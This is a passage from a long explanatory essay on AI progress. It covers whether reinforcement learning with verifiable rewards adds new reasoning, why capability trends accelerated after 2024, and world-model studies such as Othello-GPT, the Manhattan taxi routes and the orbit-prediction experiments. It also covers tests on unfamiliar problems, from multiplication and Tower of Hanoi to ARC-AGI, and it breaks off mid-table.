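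Each curve also describes one model and one set of problems. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute and had a much higher ceiling. More reinforcement learning is therefore a poor substitute for a better base model. OpenAI's breakthroughs on open mathematical problems in 2026 are consistent with this, since they began after its pretraining improved.

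### New ability, or ability left over from pretraining

If RLVR only reinforces attempts that the model already makes, it may draw out unused abilities from pretraining. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large *k*. Take a made-up test with two problems. The base model solves one of them 20% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After RLVR, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second:

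| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They tested several model families on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

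A model that makes many attempts can get a numerical answer right by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind rare successes. On the hardest school word problems that the base model solved, it produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. The base model also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR, as developers then practised it, made good reasoning more frequent but added no fundamentally new reasoning. Distillation from a stronger model could add new reasoning patterns.

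One reply is that earlier training runs were too short. ProRL, a 2025 project that Khatri and colleagues summarise, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, with several measures to keep training stable. The model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks.

Another reply is that a lower average pass@256 can hide real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but as training went on, the model lost the ability to solve others. The paper attributes the losses to training too long on the same material, which makes it harder to treat long training as a simple remedy.

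Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both outcomes. Training models on mathematics usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had reported. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark.

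They also compared the strategies in 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. After training, the answers to a question used an average of 2.66 strategies, down from 3.24. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. For one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, a much faster method.

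This doesn't establish that the strategy was new. If the base model uses a strategy 2% of the time, a sample of 16 answers will not include it 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues explain their results as a change in how often the model uses each existing strategy, without any new ones. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to almost 100%. A rise or fall in coverage is therefore only weak evidence about whether training added a new ability.

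Much of the dispute is about what "new" means. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes individual steps more reliable, so the model can complete chains of steps that it could not complete before. If a solution takes 50 steps, a model that is 80% reliable per step succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, while one that is 95% reliable succeeds about once in 13. The model can then solve a problem that it practically could not solve before, even though no single step is new. Yue and colleagues could correctly reply that the steps came from pretraining. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) also cites a proof that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the pretrained base model already produces good answers often enough.

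Studies of the models' internals have not settled the question either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features related to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end, which suggests that training created them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the probabilities of the model's outputs but did not reshape its internal representation of arithmetic errors. The studies examined different things, so both results could be correct.

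The practical meaning of "new" seems more useful for the question of scaling, because nobody can run a model 70,000 times on every problem and pick out the right answer, except where a program can check it. But the evidence on both sides comes mostly from models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and from training runs that are short by the standards of the leading companies. It doesn't show how much reinforcement learning adds at those companies, or whether systems that learn with little or no human data could go further.

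### The faster pace since 2024

If RLVR and longer reasoning were a structural change, the trend should have broken when they arrived. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The same break appears in an index of mathematics benchmarks and in METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time.

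Epoch AI's earlier date for the break, April 2024, is five months before o1's release. Developers may already have been using some reinforcement learning of this kind in ordinary models, or the estimated date may be wrong. Longer answers, more reinforcement learning and written reasoning also arrived within months of one another, so the trend can't show how much each contributed.

Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no break, and a single straight line fits its scores best. In this test, a model has five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that the break is missing because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break reliably. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics,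 where programs can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may have sped up less.

Analysts also disagree about how big the break was. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that reasoning models probably caused somewhat above-trend progress in 2025 but doesn't consider them as important as the arrival of deep learning at scale. Some also worry that developers achieved the gains by letting models write ever longer and more expensive answers, though Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against this.

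According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may have been the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI made in 2024. Judging by individual companies' scores, the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar at the time. If reinforcement learning had doubled the pace of progress and AI-assisted research had doubled it again, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's pace has roughly doubled once.

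Epoch's scores fit that description. OpenAI's models gained about 16 points a year between o1-preview and GPT-5, then about 12 a year up to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Anthropic's models gained about 9 points a year between February and September 2025, then about 18 a year up to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. These rates depend on a few models whose scores are each uncertain by two or three points.

METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but stressed that the figure was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. But moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning would not count as faster growth, so nostalgebraist's explanation remains possible. METR also warned that the index measures easily checked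 tasks and that the pace from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. Both points are also consistent with that explanation.

Outsiders can't easily weigh the two accounts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Both accounts could be partly right, since AI assistants could have helped Anthropic build its reinforcement learning.

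### Whether the tools deserve the credit

Marcus credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, including code interpreters, verification programs and the software "harnesses" that run a model and manage its work. He says the progress vindicates neurosymbolic AI, the kind of hybrid he proposed in 2022, and doesn't show that language models can improve indefinitely through scaling alone.

Marcus has a good point about training, because RLVR depends on a program that checks answers and would have no reliable reward without it. The program can be very simple, though. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, it compared the final answer with a known result or ran some tests. It contributes one bit per attempt and contains no method for solving the problem, so the model has to find one itself. In 2022 Marcus proposed a system that reasons with symbols, which would give symbolic programs a much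 larger role than checking answers.

A model can also use tools while answering, such as an interpreter that runs programs exactly. The model still has to decide that a program would help, write it, interpret the result and fix the errors. Interpreters existed long before language models could do any of this usefully. Defenders of scaling can therefore say that large models learned to use symbolic tools, much as people do, and that this learning is the achievement. It is also close to what Sutton recommended, because nobody had to write human knowledge of the subject into the system.

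Tools can't account for all the gains, because the models in Khatri and colleagues' main experiments improved at mathematics by writing a chain of thought and an answer. However, Epoch found acceleration on every measure except the one that rules out external tools, as Marcus would predict. Testing old and new models with the same tools, and then with none, would show how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves. Marcus also expects these techniques to work best in coding and mathematics, where programs can verify the results. Epoch's measures include too little outside those fields to test that prediction.

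## Tests of whether models understand or only perform

Higher scores in mathematics and coding mean people can get more useful work out of a model, with or without tools. The scores don't settle whether the model understands its subject, partly because writers use "understand" in at least three ways.

### Three meanings of understanding

The most demanding sense of "understanding" requires a link between words and the world. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended it in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They separated the form of language, such as letters or tokens, from its meaning, which they defined as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. That intention is usually about something outside language. A model trained only on form has no access to such intentions, so in their view it can't learn meaning.

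"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. Its small talk is convincing. But when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

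The example combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning. The prediction has not held up well. GPT-2 answered a similar plea with nonsense when Bender and Koller tried it, but today's models give sensible advice about bears. One could reply that these models learned from the internet, which contains far more about bears than two islanders' messages would. The claim about meaning doesn't depend on the quality of the answers, so no test score could refute it. But it applies less clearly to leading models than it did in 2020, because they now also learn from images and from the results of running programs, and Bender and Koller accepted that text paired with some other kind of data could convey meaning.

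On a second view, understanding a subject means having an internal model of it that one can use flexibly. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) takes two conditions from the philosophical literature: the system's internal states must have the same structure as the thing they represent, and the system must use that structure. Researchers can test the first condition by reading a network's internal numbers and the second by changing them.

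The third view is that understanding is just reliable performance. Evidence can settle whether a system performs reliably on any stated set of tasks, but it is a weak guide to tasks outside that set. Most of the experiments below therefore examine the system's internal model. In several of them, a system performed almost perfectly before a different test exposed a weakness.

### A board inside a move predictor

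In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without giving it the rules or a description of the board. The model had 8 layers, about 25 million parameters (inferred from its dimensions) and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move. It learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

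The researchers then trained probes, small separate networks that predict the contents of each square from the model's internal numbers. The probes could recover the board, but that showed only that the information was there. To test whether the model used it, the researchers edited the internal board, for instance by changing the colour of a disc, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position.

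At first the model seemed to store the board in a complicated form, because simple linear probes did badly at telling black discs from white ones. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, showed that the model records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which a linear probe can read easily. A probe may therefore fail because researchers looked for the wrong thing.

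Much like the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, Othello-GPT has access only to sequences of symbols, yet it formed an internal model of the board. Bender and Koller could answer that this model captures the game's structure but not what the symbols refer to, since it would fit any game with the same rules, whether people played it with discs or hats. But the result shows that next-token prediction can produce an internal model that a network uses.

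A model trained on Othello moves doesn't always learn to track the board consistently. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) retested two versions of Othello-GPT that earlier tests had rated about equally. The version trained on randomly generated games usually recognised when two different openings led to the same board. The version trained on championship games usually didn't, and it failed at once when the researchers forced it to make unexpected moves. Random games cover more unusual positions, but they are also much easier to get in bulk. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), for example, used about 133,000 championship games and nearly 24 million synthetic ones. This makes it hard to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

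### The taxi map

The same study by Vafa and colleagues, best known for its taxi experiment, starts from a problem with the usual test, which checks whether a model's next move is legal. In a game of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs tall, played until the board is full, a program that picked columns at random, with no record of the board, would make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues therefore also tested compression. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is possible after one is possible after the other, and a model with a proper map should treat them alike. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One set contained shortest routes, another contained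 shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third contained random walks. The researchers also made the models take detours, replacing some of their chosen turns with the legal turn they considered least likely:

| Training routes | Parameters | Legal next turns | Compression (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
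| Shortest | 89 million | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 1.5 billion | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 1.5 billion | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

They then drew the street map that each model's routes implied. Even the random-walk model's map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Occasional errors didn't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to genuine routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

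Vafa and colleagues drew this picture from the model's outputs, though Transformer and others reported it as showing the inside of the model. Two years later, Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the random-walk model and found an accurate map. They could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. A probe correctly predicted where a legal turn would lead 89% of the time, even from intersections it had not been trained on. The model also used the map. When the researchers overwrote its position with a different intersection one move from the destination, it made the right move from the new position in 93% of 200 trials. Writing in random intersections produced that move only 8% of the time.

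The model made errors because it misidentified the taxi's position on the map. It stores the intersections in superposition, as overlapping vectors, with most of the variation in 244 dimensions. When the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for a wrong intersection can dominate, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. The correct signal drops sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such cases make up 0.1% of positions under training conditions but 5.4% in the test. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. With detours, it removed a smaller share of failures, raising the success rate from 63% to 72%.

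This changes the original conclusion only for the random-walk model. In the models trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the position at just 13% and 17% of intersections, so the conclusion still holds for those models.

The two models with 1.5 billion parameters have the same architecture, but only the one trained on random walks learned the streets, so extra parameters alone weren't enough. That model was trained on more varied routes and nearly three times as much text, so the amount of data may also have contributed.

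A narrower random-walk model, with roughly a seventeenth of the parameters, navigated better than the large one. It avoided illegal moves on 96.7% of rides and succeeded on 77.5% of detour tests. The larger model lost its place about three times as often. It should have done so less often if width always reduced interference between overlapping vectors, as the superposition account of scaling suggests. This compares only two training runs, but it shows that a larger model with an equally good map can be worse at using it.

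Changing the training objective also helped. When another narrow model had to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, the probe for streets was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 81.9% for next-token prediction alone.

### Planetary orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths using ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained on orbits would also learn Newton's law.

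They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. If the model had organised its knowledge around Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. Its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described them, and it found a different one for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

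The test was harder than it looks because the force on a planet depends on its mass, and mass doesn't affect the orbits in the main simulation, where the planets are too light to affect the sun or one another. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the model two known forces from each test orbit. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

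A more serious objection is that the set-up made Newton's law unnecessary, because a model could solve the training task as Kepler did, by fitting a curve to a long series of past positions. It also divided each coordinate into about 7,000 tokens without indicating that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that models trained this way represented space badly. Three general assumptions were enough to produce a Newtonian model: nearby positions should have similar representations, small errors should not destabilise the predictions, and the next position should depend mainly on the most recent ones. The length of the context determined whether the transformer learned a Keplerian or a Newtonian model.

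None of these assumptions refers to gravity, so the fix is compatible with Sutton's advice to build in general methods instead of human knowledge. It is still a structural change. The original model already had ample data for predicting orbits, and more of the same data would have done little to make it use Newton's method.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each saw 450 positions from an orbit, with the force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Within one orbit only the distance varies, so anyone who tried an inverse-square law could have solved the problem from the ten examples. The models mostly did poorly, although they had certainly read about Newton's law. The result shows that these 2025 models failed to recognise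 when a law applied, but the test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since.

#### Half a world model in Othello

Vafa and colleagues used the same approach on Othello. They gave a trained transformer small sets of examples in which each board had an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and checked how it labelled new sequences of moves. A model that tracks the board should give the same label to two sequences that reach the same board. The trained transformer scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than a transformer with no previous training. It tended to give the same label to different boards that allowed the same next moves.

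Yet when the models had to learn which player had more discs on the board, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%, so something useful about the board had carried over. The taxi model also stores intersections with the same legal turns close together. Beckmann and colleagues found that this helps protect it from making illegal turns, because a turn chosen for the wrong intersection is then often legal at the right one. A model can therefore group situations by what one can do in them and still have an accurate map.

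### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A student who can define a haiku probably understands haikus. Exams work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and every example wrong. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call a set of questions a keystone if no person with a mistaken idea of the concept could answer all of them correctly. A model that passes the keystone but still misapplies the concept has what they call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. Its mistakes don't follow the human pattern, so passing an exam designed for people doesn't show that it understands the concept.

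Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it and, when asked, recognised that they didn't rhyme. Across all the models, 40% of attempts to write an example failed, as did 40% of attempts to edit one. When classifying examples, the models were wrong about 27% of the time. The reported failure rate is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that pure guessing would score 1.

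The study's main weakness is that it has no measured human baseline. The researchers give examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but plenty of students can define Pareto optimality and then misjudge a case. Without knowing how often people do this, we can't say how much of the 27% is peculiar to models. Some of the literary tasks also depend on how words sound, about which a text model has only indirect information.

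Nor does the study show whether larger models have the problem less, since the seven models differ in much more than size. It does allow one comparison that bears on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 share a base model:

| Measure (lower is better) | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified examples, doubled | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Failed attempts to write an example | 0.38 | 0.39 |
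| Failed attempts to edit an example | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Disagreement with its own examples, doubled | 0.13 | 0.04 |

R1's answers were more consistent with each other, but it wasn't better overall at using concepts. The differences in classifying and writing examples are within the margin of error, while those in editing and consistency are larger than chance would usually produce. R1 was an early reasoning model, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

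### Equal outputs from different networks

Mancoridis and colleagues infer disorder from behaviour, while Kumar and colleagues looked for it directly in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They compared small networks that each draw a single image. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and others learned the same image by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. The networks produced matching pictures in very different ways. In the evolved networks, separate parts tended to control separate features of the picture. In the trained networks, Kumar and colleagues found what they call fractured entangled representations. The network splits one idea into disconnected pieces ("fractured"), and things that should be independent interfere with one another ("entangled").

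As *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) puts it in causal terms, two representations can be equivalent in everything we observe but behave differently when someone intervenes. A fractured network might therefore pass every test and then fail when someone tries to adapt it. Kumar and colleagues use the argument to challenge the belief that representations improve as models grow. If they are right, scaling could keep improving a model's outputs without improving the representations that produce them.

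Their evidence comes from networks very different from language models, however. Training a network to reproduce a single image gives it no examples in which the mouth moves while the eyes stay still, so nothing pushes it to represent them separately. Language is full of such variation. The random-walk taxi model also learned by gradient descent, and Beckmann and colleagues could change its position without destroying the rest of its map. Its failures look like mild entanglement, since they come from intersections interfering with one another, but this interference affected how the model used its map more than the map itself.

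### What changes inside larger models

The taxi study is one of the few to compare understanding across larger language models. Vafa and colleagues gave the models puzzles about three people in three seats. If two sets of clues leave the same arrangements possible, a model should accept the same further clues after either set, which is compression again. If they leave different arrangements possible, the model should recognise which further clues fit one set but not the other, an ability labelled distinction in the table.

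| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 85% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5, 72 billion | 88% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5, 110 billion | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The larger model in each family solved more puzzles, but Llama improved mainly at distinction and Qwen only at compression. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, so a model evidently can solve them all without keeping a consistent record of which arrangements are possible. All of these models predate reasoning models, which can write out the arrangements before answering.

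Studies of internal representations mostly use Pythia, a family of open models that differ in size but were trained on the same text. Xu's *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (May 2026) examined seven of them, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A model's last step converts its internal vector into a score for each possible token. Xu tested whether distances between vectors in earlier layers reflected the directions that this step uses. The match in the late layers got worse during training in models up to 1,024 dimensions wide, even while the loss kept falling, but it persisted in models at least 2,048 dimensions wide.

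That evidence suggests that size changes how a model organises its knowledge as well as how well it predicts, and that the loss curve doesn't show the change in organisation. But Xu traced the small models' decline to a few dominant directions that hid the useful structure. Removing those directions recovered the structure, so the small models had not lost the information.

Xu has also since rewritten the paper. The November version, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), no longer lists an effect of size among its contributions. It reports that some changes to a representation barely move the token scores but alter the prediction several times as much as random changes of the same length. For example, if a model scores "cup" and "glass" almost equally, a tiny shift in their relative scores can change which one it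 predicts, while a large shift among thousands of implausible words has no effect. The May result relied on distances between representations, which can miss such differences, and is best treated as a hypothesis for now.

Other studies also found that larger models differ from smaller ones, but not that they improve in every respect. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) found that larger Pythia models, up to 12 billion parameters, devote more of their internal space to combinations of neighbouring tokens and less to single tokens. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) found that their completions were closer to the ones people write. But *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), by Melody Li, Agrawal and colleagues, found that models of very different sizes pass through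 the same three phases in pretraining. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), which measured how closely representations resemble a branching tree, found that size alone predicted little and that its effect could reverse from one subject to another.

In the clearest mixed result, a larger model was better than a smaller one at resisting a false claim in its context but worse at ignoring irrelevant words. Language models tend to favour words that have just appeared, even where they don't belong. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured how much a misleading word's score rises when the word appears in the context. When the context was a false statement on the subject, the score rose by 4.85 in the Pythia model with 410 million parameters and by 2.06 in the one with 12 billion. When the context was random text, it rose by 1.68 in the smaller model and 2.78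 in the larger. A single measure that averaged the two conditions would have shown a modest improvement with scale.

The largest Pythia model has less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters, and none of the Pythia models had the reinforcement learning now used to train leading models. The evidence here on the largest systems is almost entirely behaviour, such as answers to puzzles, definitions and orbit problems. Judging by behaviour alone can make an accurate map look like nonsense, as it did with the taxi model. Vafa and colleagues couldn't retrain o3, Claude or Gemini for their orbit test because the companies keep the models' parameters private, so at present only the developers could run the experiments that would settle whether these models understand or only perform.

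## Problems unlike the training data

Outsiders can't retrain the leading models, but they can test them on problems whose answers were not in the training text. Critics such as Marcus have long predicted that the models would fail on such problems. These critics think a trained network only interpolates, meaning it is reliable only on problems close to its training examples.

The claim is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of how "close" a problem is to the training data. A multiplication that no one has ever written down is a new problem, but the method for solving it is completely familiar. Researchers first tested models on longer versions of familiar tasks, then on games with hidden rules. In 2026, models also started proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is much harder to explain as interpolation.

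### Longer multiplications and bigger puzzles

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) tested language models on multiplication because the school method repeats the same few steps for numbers of any length. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right. After they trained GPT-3 on many multiplications, it was almost perfect at the sizes in its training data but failed at larger ones. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of a calculation to pieces they had already seen, without learning the procedure. They also proved that a model with a fixed chance of error on each partial product will almost certainly get a long enough multiplication wrong, even if it adds perfectly.

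The proof would also apply to a person who never checked their work. Reasoning models, which write out the partial products and can check them, do much better. The computer scientist Yuntian Deng found in early 2025 that OpenAI's o3-mini could multiply numbers of up to about 13 digits before it began to struggle, a much higher limit than earlier models had. A model that can run code avoids the limit altogether.

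*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, applied the same idea to puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Adding a disc makes the solution longer without changing the rules. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. Every model's accuracy fell to zero on the largest puzzles.

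*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected to how the study had scored the models. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767. At roughly 10 tokens a move, the answer would take about 330,000 tokens, but the models were limited to 64,000. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the models lost marks for failing to solve them. The comment also argued that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty, since Hanoi takes many moves but involves hardly any choices.

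These objections explain only the failures on the largest puzzles. A solution to the ten-disc Hanoi puzzle would fit into about 10,000 tokens, and the models failed there too. Claude could also solve a Hanoi puzzle that took 31 moves but not a solvable river crossing that took 11. The Apple researchers suspected that the web contains few examples of such crossings, and the interpolation account would predict that models do worse on puzzles they have rarely seen. But the study tested models from early 2025, and later ones have mastered harder puzzles whose rules they had to discover themselves.

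### Losing count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, reduced rule-following to the single rule of adding one for every "a" in a row. They tested 126 model variants with tools switched off. Each model began with 16 rows of around 32 letters and moved on to longer rows as long as its average error stayed below 5% of the length. Every model had a limit far below the amount of text it could officially take in. The counts were usually exact up to that limit but became guesses beyond it, most often 500, even when the true number was far from 500.

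The researchers also looked inside Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters that made its first error at 27 letters. One direction in its internal numbers tracked the count accurately until the point where the answers went wrong. Dai and Fan compare this to counting on fingers. Changing the letter or the separator also changed how far several models could count, which would be odd if they had a general concept of counting.

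Reasoning versions of the same models often used several times as many tokens but counted hardly any further. This is surprising, because a chain of thought could store a running tally. However, the prompt asked for a single number, and the most efficient models can't have written much of a tally, because they used only about two tokens per letter in total, roughly what the letter and its comma take up in the prompt.

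Dai and Fan conclude that larger models and more training won't be enough for reliable rule-following, which they say needs structural support such as persistent variables or external memory. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion, since newer models could often count further. The abruptness of the failure is more worrying in practice, because a model that has lost track of a long task may keep giving confident answers, and nothing in those answers shows when they stopped being reliable.

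### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill alone proves little, because developers can produce almost any level of it by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice. His measure scores a system on how much a task differs from those it has met before, then divides that score by the prior knowledge and experience the system needed. By this measure, the 100-hour student in Sutskever's comparison is more intelligent.

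Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that need only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. In ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with interactive games that have no instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games and 110 that the organisers keep private.

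*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, measures efficiency by the number of actions a player takes. For each completed level,

score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

Because the penalty is squared, a model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%. At launch every leading model scored below 1%, and the penalty alone may not explain scores that low. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the organisers planned to stop a model at five times the human number of attempts. If that limit applied to actions, a model that completed every level just within it would still have scored 4%, so the early models must have failed to complete nearly all the levels.

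Sources differ on the human baseline. The Decoder described it at launch as the second-best of ten first-time players, while *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes it as an upper-median player. If the foundation relaxed the baseline, scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable.

The score also covers only part of Chollet's definition. It doesn't measure how long a model reasons between actions or how much it practised on similar games during training.

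### What raised the ARC-AGI scores

Making models larger raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 only a little. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, the foundation reported that a version of o3 had scored 75.7%, although o3's pretraining loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's. Most of the increase must have come from reasoning and the training for it, which included the public practice puzzles. Using 172 times as much compute, mainly on many more attempts at each puzzle, raised the score to 87.5%.

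Cheap systems built around search and revision did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize (2025) credited that year's progress to "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. The best contest entry reached 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% a year later. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, scored 91.25% with open models and no internet access. Anthropic's much more general Claude Opus 5 scored about the same, 90.4%, on a different set of puzzles.

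Even very small systems can solve some of these puzzles. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that uses no neural network and instead searches for short rules that explain the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at $0.000035 each.

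Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to nearly perfect within six months:

| Model | Standard set-up | With reasoning kept between actions |
|---|---|---|
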